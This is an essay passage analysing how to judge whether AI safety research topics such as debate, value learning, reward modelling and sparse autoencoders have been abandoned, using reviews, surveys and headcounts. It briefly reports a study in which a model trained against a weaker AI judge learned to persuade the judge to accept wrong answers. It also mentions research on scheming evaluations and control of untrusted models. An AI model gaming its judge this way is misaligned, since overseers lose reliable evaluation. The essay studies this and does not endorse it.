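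Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, is a clear example of a new topic. The 2025 review lists 17 publications about it.

The removed headings are harder to interpret. One of them, shard theory, describes a trained system as a bundle of competing influences, or "shards". Its 2023 entry named two people, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, and referred readers to activation engineering, also called activation steering. In 2025 activation engineering had its own heading with 15 publications, and Turner was listed under a newer training method. Shard theory may have lost its following, but at least one of its main researchers was still active and a closely related method was thriving. Cyborgism, in which researchers use language models as thinking aids, may have lost its heading because so many people now work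 that way, though the compilers don't give a reason.

Many other headings disappeared because the compilers changed their approach. They describe the 2025 list as less "charisma-based" and more about types of solution, so most headings named after an organisation are gone, including "EleutherAI interp". Nora Belrose, the first person named under that heading in 2024, appears in 2025 under a heading about using models to align other models. Someone who compared only the headings would have recorded the topic as dead.

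### The Graveyards

Leech wrote in 2023 that the field's active topics had changed completely in the five years since he joined it. His list of dead ideas, in *Appendices to the live agendas*, suggests a less drastic change. At least nine entries in this first "Graveyard" have a note pointing to a successor or to similar work elsewhere. Some had new names, such as impact measures (ways to penalise an AI system for side effects), which had become "power aversion". "Oracle AI", a proposal for systems that only answer questions, was listed because it had been absorbed into work on language models, nearly all of which now fitted the description.

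Other entries have no such note. One is quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few actions instead of always taking the best one. But the main review still had an active heading for "mild optimisation", which has the same purpose, so work had stopped on only one method of achieving it. Two more entries, on value learning and on Redwood's interpretability work, are followed by a question mark.

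The 2023 Graveyard also included debate, with a note that people now called it by other names. By 2025, "Debate" was an active heading again, with six publications.

The 2025 review ends with its own Graveyard and a separate list of active groups without public output. The compilers checked most entries on both lists with people involved, but don't say which entries these people confirmed, when the work stopped or why. Other available details vary by entry.

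| Entry | List | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture: Cognitive Software | Active, no public output | The compilers found no output. They had found none in 2023 either, but listed the company's project among the active topics that year |
| Coordinal Research | Active, no public output | The compilers found no output from the organisation, but list a piece co-written by its researcher Jacques Thibodeau under another heading |
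| Workshop Labs | Active, no public output | The compilers found no output |
| Half of FAIR, including JEPA | Graveyard | No reason given. The review still names an alignment team at FAIR |
| Science of Evals | Graveyard | No reason given. The entry ends with "but see", so the compilers knew of related work |

Conjecture's move down the list reflects a rule change. In 2023 a topic needed only one active person to count as live, but from 2024 it also needed public output, so Conjecture may have been doing as much in 2025 as in 2023.

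FAIR is a research laboratory at Meta, and JEPA is a design for models that predict abstract features of the world instead of exact pixels or words. JEPA's main advocate, Yann LeCun, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to continue this research at a new company. The entry may be right about FAIR, but it is wrong if it means work on JEPA had ended.

Researchers were also still working toward the aim of "Science of Evals", which was to make the testing of models more rigorous. The year's publications listed in the same review include one on best practices for building tests of AI agents and another on making alignment audits more scientific. None of the five entries is good evidence that a whole topic was abandoned.

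### Errors that readers caught

Steven Byrnes studies how the human brain produces social instincts, hoping that some future AI systems could have similar ones. In 2023 the appendix listed him under biological approaches, alongside ideas such as using brain data to label training examples. Byrnes replied that he had never done anything remotely like that, and Leech promised him a section in the main review.

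The 2024 review left the topic out. The compilers restored the heading after Byrnes commented that he was still working on it and had just published an update. In 2025 they renamed the topic, moved it to another part of the list, and included six publications under it. Byrnes had worked on the same problem throughout, but an analyst using the original version of each review would have recorded a topic that was misdescribed, then disappeared, then returned as a different topic. Because the topic had an estimated staff of one, its inclusion depended entirely on whether the compilers remembered him. They warn readers that an omission is not strong evidence about a paper's or researcher's relevance.

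Another error came from the language-model pipeline. The 2025 entry on AE Studio, a company that tries out overlooked alignment ideas, listed three publications under invented titles, though the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critical article that didn't exist, with a placeholder in place of a web address. A commenter from the company spotted these errors, supplied the correct titles, and wondered how many other sections had the same problem.

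The compilers had used language models for only one simple task at a time, watched the results closely, and asked dozens of people to check the draft. The invented titles got through anyway, probably because they sounded like AE Studio's work. A program could have caught them by comparing each title with the one on the linked page. The number of publications, three, happened to be right, so an analyst who only counted them would not have noticed the error.

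Other flaws do affect the counts. The 34 publications under capability evaluations include two that appear twice and Open Philanthropy's request for proposals, which isn't research. Papers can also appear under several headings. One on training models not to scheme is listed under OpenAI, scheming and red-teaming.

The reviews are also weak on criticism, which is one of the few direct signs of a topic's standing. In 2024 a reader noticed that Nate Soares's supposed critique of guaranteed safe AI was actually his attempt to summarise the plan. The 2023 review had cited Soares as a critic of the same research. The 2025 review describes its coverage of technical criticism as probably still poor.

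### A systematic review

*AI Safety for Everyone*, from February 2025, is a systematic review, a more formal method in which researchers choose search terms and inclusion rules in advance, apply them to publication databases, and classify the papers that pass. It covers mainly peer-reviewed research. It found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as adversarial robustness and interpretability, and argues that people shouldn't equate AI safety with preventing human extinction.

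Another team could repeat such a search and get nearly the same papers, which isn't possible when the rule for inclusion is "vibes". Repeating it every year would also give a trend that didn't depend on how hard the compilers had looked. But a search of peer-reviewed work leaves out most of what appears on forums, and it would probably have missed Byrnes every year. It also doesn't involve asking researchers whether they have stopped working on a topic, so a topic that has moved inside a company would look the same as an abandoned one.

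### A table of events

The table of events behind the genealogy of AI safety covers 2005 to June 2026 and includes papers, grants, laws and the founding of organisations. Each row gives the year, the people or organisation responsible, the topic, a source and how confident the author is. The table also records events that reviews of active research tend to leave out, such as the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

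The genealogy groups agent foundations, value learning, forecasting and broad thinking about humanity's future under "foundations and strategy", one of its topic families. This family's share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, which the genealogy presents as a move from philosophy to empirical work.

The number of events on foundations and strategy hardly changed between the first period and the last. It was six out of nine (67%) in the first period and about five out of 82 (6%), not counting grants, in the last. Because the first period lasted nine years and the last only two and a half, the yearly rate rose from about 0.7 to 2. The share fell because the table has many more events of other kinds in the last period, including 26 on governance.

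The share probably did fall in reality, since the Wilson interval for six out of nine runs from 35% to 88%, far above 6%. But the events aren't a random sample. The author covered recent years in much more detail than early ones, and warns that the number of events shows how much was recorded, not how much happened. Every event in the table before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, whereas later events include single papers and political summits, so an institute that employed philosophers for 19 years counts as much as one paper.

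The table also records beginnings much better than endings. It lists 24 foundings for 2024 alone, but only three closures and 11 changes of direction since 2005. A topic's last event doesn't show when research on it stopped. Reward modelling has no event after 2017, although the genealogy's own count of preprints on it and on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

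## Surveys and headcounts of researchers

A paper shows that somebody worked on a topic, but not whether they still think it is promising, whether they plan to continue or, if they have stopped, why. Researchers could answer all of these questions, though most surveys have asked them only how promising topics are.

Surveys that ask about people's plans could give early warning of a topic's rise or decline. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* includes answers from 61 people about what they would do after AGISF, an introductory course on AI safety. Most expected to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two said they would seek funding. Asking which topics people plan to work on would suggest what the next papers will be about, although people often don't carry out such plans.

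### Which topics alignment researchers find promising

In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers through an anonymous form posted on LessWrong. The form took 10 to 15 minutes, according to AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers*. The company offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible response. It gave $3,720, which covers 93 responses, so about a quarter of the respondents were either ineligible or didn't choose a recipient. The response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many researchers saw the post.

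Respondents rated groups of topics taken from Leech's 2023 review. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, give this order, from most to least promising:

1. Evaluations and interpretability.
2. Work on training and correcting current models, such as removing deception.
3. Getting AI systems to solve alignment.
4. Theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility (building systems that let people correct them).

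These ratings concern promise, not what people were working on. Somebody could rate evaluations highly and spend every day on theory.

AE Studio favours neglected approaches and expected most of them to fall under theory, so it would not have wanted theory to be rated low. Recruiting on LessWrong probably didn't cause the low rating, since theory is much more visible there than at conferences. But no respondent named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for years the largest group working on agent foundations, as their employer. Naming an employer was optional, so some MIRI staff may have taken part. The published ranking also treats theory as a single category, and agent foundations might have ranked higher or lower on its own.

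The survey also asked respondents to predict how the community would answer. They predicted the order of the topics accurately but were wrong about other things, such as how soon their colleagues expected human-level AI. Each topic's reputation was evidently common knowledge. Some respondents may have repeated it instead of giving their own judgement, especially as only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Most of the others had hardly had time to take up a topic and abandon it.

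### A ranking of 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used a much finer list in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which divided research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas. The institute invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written papers it had chosen as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied, a response rate of 10%.

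Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

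O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score. Only 76 areas had at least three raters for both statements, and these are some of them.

| Area | Rank | Raters | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 3–4 | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 3 | 4 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 7–8 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
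| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Debate | 32 | 10 | 4.10 | 3.50 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 10 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 11 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 69 | 10 | 3.10 | 2.80 |

Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, belongs to agent foundations. Feature and circuit analysis is central to mechanistic interpretability. These two topics have almost the same score, although interpretability has more papers than any other safety topic. A low rank is therefore poor evidence that a topic is in decline. Another part of interpretability ranks 13th, so how promising experts consider interpretability depends on which part the survey asks about.

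The rankings depend on very few answers. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", it would have dropped to sixth. An average close to neutral can also hide disagreement. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, with an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of answers fit those figures (5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1), and neither includes a neutral answer.

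The wording probably also lowers the ranking of theoretical research. A result in agent foundations could take ten years to affect real systems, and $10 million over two years may be more than a small group of mathematicians could spend well. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term research at a disadvantage. Because people rated whole categories, the 11 who judged embedded agency probably included many specialists in neighbouring areas, such as formal verification. The ranking doesn't measure the opinion of the whole field or of embedded agency researchers.

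The 29 areas with too few raters include every area listed under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. The survey reached too few of the people who work on these subjects, which are still active. Silva counted 1,213 papers on AI ethics at ten conferences in 2025.

### Do machine learning researchers want more safety research?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences since 2016. It contacts everyone it can find who published at the chosen venues in the previous year, so the sample doesn't depend on who reads a particular forum. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people responded out of 18,459 with working addresses (15%). The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents received $50.

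One survey question asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the share who answered "more" or "much more". The last column gives the Wilson interval.

| Year | People asked this question | Wanted more | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | 42–57% |
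| 2022 | 263 | 68% | 62–73% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | 67–72% |

The rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be chance, but the change between 2022 and 2023 could be. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 and had not yet released the results when it discussed its methods in its *FAQ* in October 2025.

Safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, but this can't explain the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had wanted more safety research, 67% of the other respondents would still have wanted it.

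AI Impacts also checked whether changes to its survey affected the answers. In 2023 it expanded the survey from two venues to six, and found similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues. It added research on bias to its examples of safety research, but showed the new example to only a random half of the respondents. The two halves gave similar answers, so the change in wording can't have produced a false trend.

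The question can still mislead over time, because "currently" refers to a different amount of research in each survey. Suppose somebody thinks 4% of machine learning papers should be about safety. At the three conferences in the forum post on machine learning research, the actual share was 1.5% in 2023 and 6.1% in 2025. They would have answered "more" in 2023 and "less" in 2025 without changing their mind. If the share of respondents wanting more falls in a later survey, respondents may value safety research less, or it may have grown to the size they wanted.

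Another question in the same survey uses a different baseline, other problems in AI. It describes an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. 31% said working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems, and 30% said it was less valuable. Many researchers therefore think alignment is important without thinking that more people should work on it now. Neither question covers particular topics within alignment.

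### Surveys from 2026

Several expert consultations from 2026 covered related questions but did not ask who works on what. Participants commented on several drafts of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so it records what they could agree on but not how many preferred each topic. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to judge 24 risks. The answers don't show which research topics the experts favour, because an expert worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks might favour evaluations, safeguards or better security, or think that research won't help.

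### Counting staff

A headcount does not depend on who answers a survey, but somebody has to assign each person to a topic. In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) raised these figures to about 600 and 500. He used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated the number of staff at each one from its website.

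McAleese gives every organisation a single category. Adding up his entries for active technical organisations gives these totals.

| Category | Full-time staff | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AISI (50) |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
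| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | David Krueger's group (15) |
| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs and Palisade Research (6 each) |
| AI control | 11 | Redwood Research (10) |
| Alignment of several AI systems together | 11 | Vincent Conitzer's group (8) |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research (5) |
| Eight smaller categories | 30 | PIBBSS, ACS and Epoch AI (5 each) |
| Total | 604 | |

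McAleese counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers, although the company also works on other topics. If only half of them work on interpretability, the topic's total falls to 102. The total for AI control is probably much too low. McAleese puts UK AISI and three AI companies in other categories, so the total leaves out the control researchers whom the 2025 Shallow review lists there. Nearly a third of the staff are in the miscellaneous category and so have no topic.

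The overall growth is also uncertain. McAleese's table lists one staff number for each organisation, with a founding year and sometimes a closing year, so his yearly curve seems to apply today's staff numbers to the past. Google DeepMind would then have had 30 safety researchers in 2010. This method gives 386 technical staff in 2022, so the rise to 604 is 56%, not a doubling. Organisations that existed by 2022 have 294 of the 489 non-technical staff in the table. Some of them have certainly grown since, but much of the apparent fivefold rise probably comes from organisations that the earlier estimate missed.

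This method also can't show a topic declining inside an organisation that stays open. The headcount for agent foundations falls from 18 in 2023 to 8 in 2025 only because the table records MIRI, with ten staff, as closed in 2024. MIRI still exists, and McAleese's table of non-technical organisations lists it as an advocacy group with five staff. He doesn't record what happened to the researchers, some of whom could have continued this work elsewhere.

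Readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and said that many Chinese groups were missing. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher also objected that the post leaves out many academics because it counts people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. McAleese agreed. The 2025 Shallow review includes ordinary training of models to behave well, and gives a figure of over 500 people for that topic alone.

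### Comparing people with posts

Surveys and forum counts can give different impressions of the same community. One EA Forum user noted that roughly half of the top posts were about AI, while only about a third of respondents to a community survey seemed concerned about its risks. The user thought the gap might exist because AI was a fad. Another user corrected the survey figure, explaining that 31% had chosen AI as their top cause but between 86% and 96% were concerned about it.

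The forum therefore seems to give AI too much or too little attention, depending on the question. Differences in how much people write could also explain the gap without any fad. If 31 out of 100 users put AI first and each writes two posts about it for every one that each other user writes on another subject, 47% of the posts will be about AI.

Two surveys can differ just as much. AE Studio also surveyed effective altruists, and readers noticed that its results didn't match those of another survey of the community. Replying to a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one of the authors suspected that most of the difference came from the samples. AE Studio looked for people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, while the other survey included people who were still deciding what to pursue. If the two surveys had come from different years,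 a reader could have mistaken the difference for a change of opinion.

### A survey that could detect abandonment

None of these surveys follows the same researchers as they change topic. AE Studio and O'Brien et al. each ran a single anonymous survey, and AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors each time. Even perfectly accurate surveys of this kind would show only the net change in the number of people working on a topic. If a topic has 20 researchers in each of two years, the same 20 may have stayed, or 15 may have left and 15 others joined.

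A panel, which asks the same people again each year, would show the difference. It would need to work roughly like this:

1. List everyone who worked on the topic in a starting year, using papers, preprints, forum posts, grants and staff pages. An open call on LessWrong would miss people who had stopped reading it.
2. Ask them to describe their current work in their own words and estimate how much time they spend on each part. Assign the topics afterwards from a fixed list, so that a new name doesn't look like new work.
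3. The next year, show them their earlier answer and ask whether they still do that work, and what they call it now.
4. If they have stopped, ask when and why, and whether they know of anyone who is continuing. Possible reasons include a lack of money, a new job, an answer to the question, or a loss of faith in the approach.
5. Add newcomers to the topic every year, but keep contacting those who have left.

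The fourth step matters most because it would help distinguish abandoned topics from those that are complete or that other people are continuing.

People who leave a topic are more likely to stop answering surveys about it. Suppose a panel starts with 40 people. Two years later 24 reply, and six of them have stopped working on the topic. That is a quarter of those who replied, but the true share of the original 40 could be anywhere from 15% (if all 16 missing people still work on it) to 55% (if none do). Looking up the missing people's publications would narrow the range. If ten of them had recent papers on the topic, at most 30% of the original group could have stopped.

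The panel couldn't be fully anonymous, because the organisers would have to match each person's answers from year to year. They could keep names separate from answers and publish only totals, but in a topic with eight researchers it might still be obvious who had given which reason. Some people would also hesitate to say that they left because of an employer or funder.

Cost is a smaller problem. Surveying 100 people once a year for five years, at the $50 per response that AI Impacts paid, would cost $25,000 plus the organisers' time. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers the panel gave in April and May 2026, but these were about their forecasts and not their own research. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) is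 a small precedent among AI researchers. It drew on interviews with 97 of them and looked at whether conversations about alignment had effects that lasted for months.

A cheaper substitute is to ask people once about both the present and the past. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked survey respondents how much AI tools increased the value of their work in March 2025 and March 2026, and what they expected for March 2027. The typical answers were 1.3, 2 and 2.5 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier evidence that people overestimate such gains. Most researchers can probably remember last year's topic more accurately than last year's productivity. Their accounts of why they left it are less reliable, since somebody who left for a better-paid job may later remember having had doubts about the research. Surveying only current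 alignment researchers would also miss everyone who had left the field, so the survey would have to start from an old list of names.

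## What a fall in counts can mean other than abandonment

Nobody runs such a panel, so people who call a topic dead usually infer from a fall in papers that researchers have abandoned it. This inference is sound only if other explanations for the fall are unlikely. A count can also fall because a topic has been absorbed into another, renamed, completed or left dormant, or because the work goes unpublished. These causes should have different effects on citations, funding and what the researchers do next.

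### Absorption: reward modelling

The last reward modelling event in the genealogy's table is from 2017, when Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others published a method for training systems on people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour. But the genealogy's yearly count of preprints matching the topic rose from 25 in 2021 to 43, 275, 1,010 and then 1,777 in 2025.

It is debatable whether these papers are all on the same topic, because the genealogy's broadened query covers RLHF, reward models and preference optimisation. That includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. On a strict definition, a paper on DPO is about replacing reward modelling.

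Even so, false matches can't be hiding a decline. The number of relevant papers would have fallen since 2021 only if fewer than 25 of the 1,777 papers from 2025 (1.4%) were relevant. The genealogy's corpus of safety preprints grew elevenfold over the same period, so the topic would have lost share only if fewer than about 270 (15%) were relevant.

The size of the rise is much less certain. Most of the reward learning papers that Toner and Acharya found came from robotics, and few of those could have used the phrases in the genealogy's query. So the 71-fold increase measures the spread of one family of methods for language models rather than the growth of all research on learning goals from people.

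"Absorbed" is a fair description of what happened to RLHF. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, post-training teams do this work at most AI companies, and most of the industry funds it. But the original alignment question is still open. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes how a model trained for long enough against a reward model or an AI judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. A method can thrive while its safety problems are neglected, so a count of RLHF papers can't show how many people work on those problems.

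To test for absorption, someone could read 100 of the papers from 2025 and count the authors who mention safety as an aim and those who had worked on alignment before. Citations to the 2017 paper are a weaker test, because people often stop citing the source of a standard method.

### Renaming: value learning

The genealogy has no event for value learning after 2021. Its author classes the topic as absorbed. The 2025 Shallow review uses newer terms for several kinds of work that might be its successors:

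- Assistance games: a person and a machine both try to achieve the person's goal, but the machine doesn't know the goal and has to learn it from the person.
- Model values: researchers measure which preferences a trained model already has, and try to change them.
- Character training: developers shape a model's personality so that it has traits such as honesty.
- Model specs and constitutions: people write down values and rules in ordinary language, and developers train the model to follow them.

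The 2025 Shallow review lists 14, 13 and 11 publications for the last three. It links all three to the same problem, that human values are "fragile and hard to specify". This link is too broad to prove that value learning has been renamed, because the review also makes it for the filtering of harmful training data.

Only assistance games are clearly the same topic as value learning, and they too have changed names, since they were called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016. Writing a constitution is close to the opposite of value learning, which was meant to spare people from writing the goal down in full. Studies of model values examine what a model has already learned rather than how to teach it. Both address the problem that motivated value learning, so they are better described as its successors than as new names for it.

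Whether value learning has grown or declined depends on which research counts as its successor. It is among the largest topics in the field if RLHF is included, as in the 2025 taxonomy by the researcher in Berkeley, but a small one if only assistance games are. A search for "value learning" doesn't measure the topic's size under either definition.

A pure renaming should be easy to recognise, because the same people publish under the new term and cite their own earlier papers, and somebody usually explains the change. If the new papers come from different people with different aims, the old topic may have declined even though many people still work on its problem. Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of assistance games, is a mixed case. The 2025 Shallow review lists her under post-training of language models, where people's preferences are still central but the methods are different.

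### Work that doesn't become a paper

Companies can continue a topic without publishing papers on it. In November 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan posted an update on LessWrong about Anthropic's research on debate between AI systems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the work involved training models to debate questions about a text, with each debater assigned the wrong answer half of the time. A count of conference papers would not include this post, and Leech's appendix put debate in its Graveyard the same year.

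In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a long forum post of results that they had not considered a good fit for a paper. OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, the reports of about 60 pages that accompany its new models. A card can cover many experiments but adds at most one document to a count.

These cases are known only because the companies eventually published something. Work that stays private is harder to find, and a nonprofit can keep its research private too, as MIRI did for several years. The best evidence that private work is continuing is that the researchers still have the same jobs. If a team stops publishing but its members are still there and the company is still hiring for it, the company probably hasn't abandoned the work. If all the members have left, the company may have ended the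 work, although the researchers may be continuing it elsewhere.

### Dormancy and revival: debate

OpenAI researchers proposed debate in 2018. They hoped a person could judge an answer they couldn't have worked out alone, because one debater would point out the flaws in the other's argument. The table uses the dated list of posts in LessWrong's *Debate (AI safety technique)*, as of 7 April 2026. The last column counts only posts with "debate" or "debating" in the title and excludes one about a new site feature.

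| Year | Posts with the tag | Posts with debate in the title |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 3 |
| 2019 | 5 | 4 |
| 2020 | 17 | 12 |
| 2021 | 7 | 3 |
| 2022 | 15 | 6 |
| 2023 | 9 | 5 |
| 2024 | 12 | 6 |
| 2025 | 36 | 6 |
| 2026 (to 7 April) | 9 | 1 |

Some researchers were still working on debate between 8 April 2021 and 11 April 2022, although only one post got the tag in that time, and it was a general overview of alignment. On 12 April 2022 Sam Bowman published "A Small Negative Result on Debate", and Kenton and colleagues cite two experiments from 2022 in which people debated questions about a text. Debate didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy in either. Experiments like these take months, so at least part of the gap in posts was a delay between research and publication.

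The tag also exaggerates the revival. It has three times as many posts in 2025 as in 2024, but the number with "debate" in the title stayed at six. Most of the others are about different subjects. One, for example, argues against violence as a safety strategy. At least one relevant post from 2025 lacks the tag. It describes a theoretical problem with debate, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites it.

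The revival is much clearer in papers. In 2023 researchers found that debate helped judges when skilled people were debating but not when GPT-4 was. Results from 2024 were positive when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and mixed otherwise. At least seven papers on debate followed between February and November 2026. In May, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied the use of debate in training. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), from October, calls debate one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight. The topic has also received public money, with Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funding *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. This list of papers isn't a count, but it would be hard to explain if researchers had abandoned debate.

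In the most direct test so far, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model soon learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge accepted the solution less often, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

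Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's replies. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Other results from 2026 are also mixed. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Research on a topic can revive even if its method hasn't been shown to work.

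The most likely reason for the revival is that language models became good enough to debate. The early experiments needed human debaters, but by 2026 researchers could train models to play the debate game. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 proposal, also kept working on debate, co-writing theoretical papers on it in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Someone who looked up his later work would have been less likely to call the topic abandoned.

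### Sleeping beauties

People who study science call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if others ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this for 22 million papers. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and add up how far the actual citations fall below the line:

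B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper with 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 citations in successive years scores 12, while one with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 scores 0. The paper "wakes" in the year when its citations are furthest below the line, which here is the fifth year, just before the jump.

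Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, which receive few citations for years and then many. Many of the strongest cases became influential more than 50 years after publication, often in another discipline. In physics, papers on the same subject tended to be neglected and rediscovered together, which suggests that whole topics can be too. Alignment research is too young to have shown such long delays.

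The score can't predict which little-cited papers will later gain citations. The first paper in the example would have scored 0 a year before its jump, because its peak was then only two citations. Debate is more like a topic that was active, went quiet and returned than a sleeping beauty in the strict sense, since people discussed the 2018 proposal within days. The score would miss that pattern if the first peak was the highest.

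### Has any topic been completed?

None of the cases here qualifies as a completed topic, although researchers have answered some narrower questions. One of the clearest examples comes from debate. The 2018 paper showed that, if both sides play perfectly, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem (no faster than some fixed power of it), however long it takes. This result assumes that the judge can make only quick checks and that the number of rounds also grows polynomially.

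That answered a question about an ideal game, but didn't show how to train a model to play it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, and tries to develop a theory of it. Similarly, the early experiments gave a negative answer for short debates between people about a text, and researchers went on to study other kinds of debate.

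RLHF is the other obvious candidate for a solved problem, since it works well enough for companies to rely on it. But a model can still learn to exploit its reward model, so researchers have solved an engineering problem without settling whether the method would be safe for much more capable systems.

If a topic is complete, specialists should agree that some result answers its main question. New papers on that question would then become rare, while citations to the result would stay steady or grow. Alignment topics seldom reach this point because their main questions are about future systems, so a success on today's models usually raises the question of whether it will hold for later ones.

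### Sparse autoencoders: more papers after a team leaves

Conversely, counts can fail to show that researchers have lost confidence in a topic. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features, were a major focus of interpretability research in 2024. On 26 March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving them lower priority.

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks the detector hadn't seen. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity was nearly perfect. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the simple classifier on the new tricks. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

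Smith and colleagues said this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar failures on other tasks. They suspected the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. But they said they weren't committing to giving up on them, still found them useful for exploring strange behaviour, and might return to them if the main problems became easier to solve.

The next table compares posts in LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* category with the 138 papers on language models and related systems surveyed in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026).

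| Year | LessWrong posts with the tag | Studies in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 19 | 1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 18 |
| 2025 | 42 | 53 |
| 2026 | 10 (to 24 April) | 66 (to 12 October) |

Posts fell by 60% in 2025 while the number of studies nearly tripled. The team's announcement can't have started the fall, because posts had already dropped from 39 in July–September 2024 to 24 in October–December and 18 in January–March 2025. Forum users may already have been losing confidence. Some may also have moved to conferences, and volunteers may not have tagged all the recent posts.

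Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that their figures aren't a growth curve. They searched mainly for publications from 2024 onwards, and they date each study by its published version, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts as 2025. But they also cite preprints on sparse autoencoders from as late as September 2026, so other researchers were clearly still working on them nearly 18 months after the announcement.

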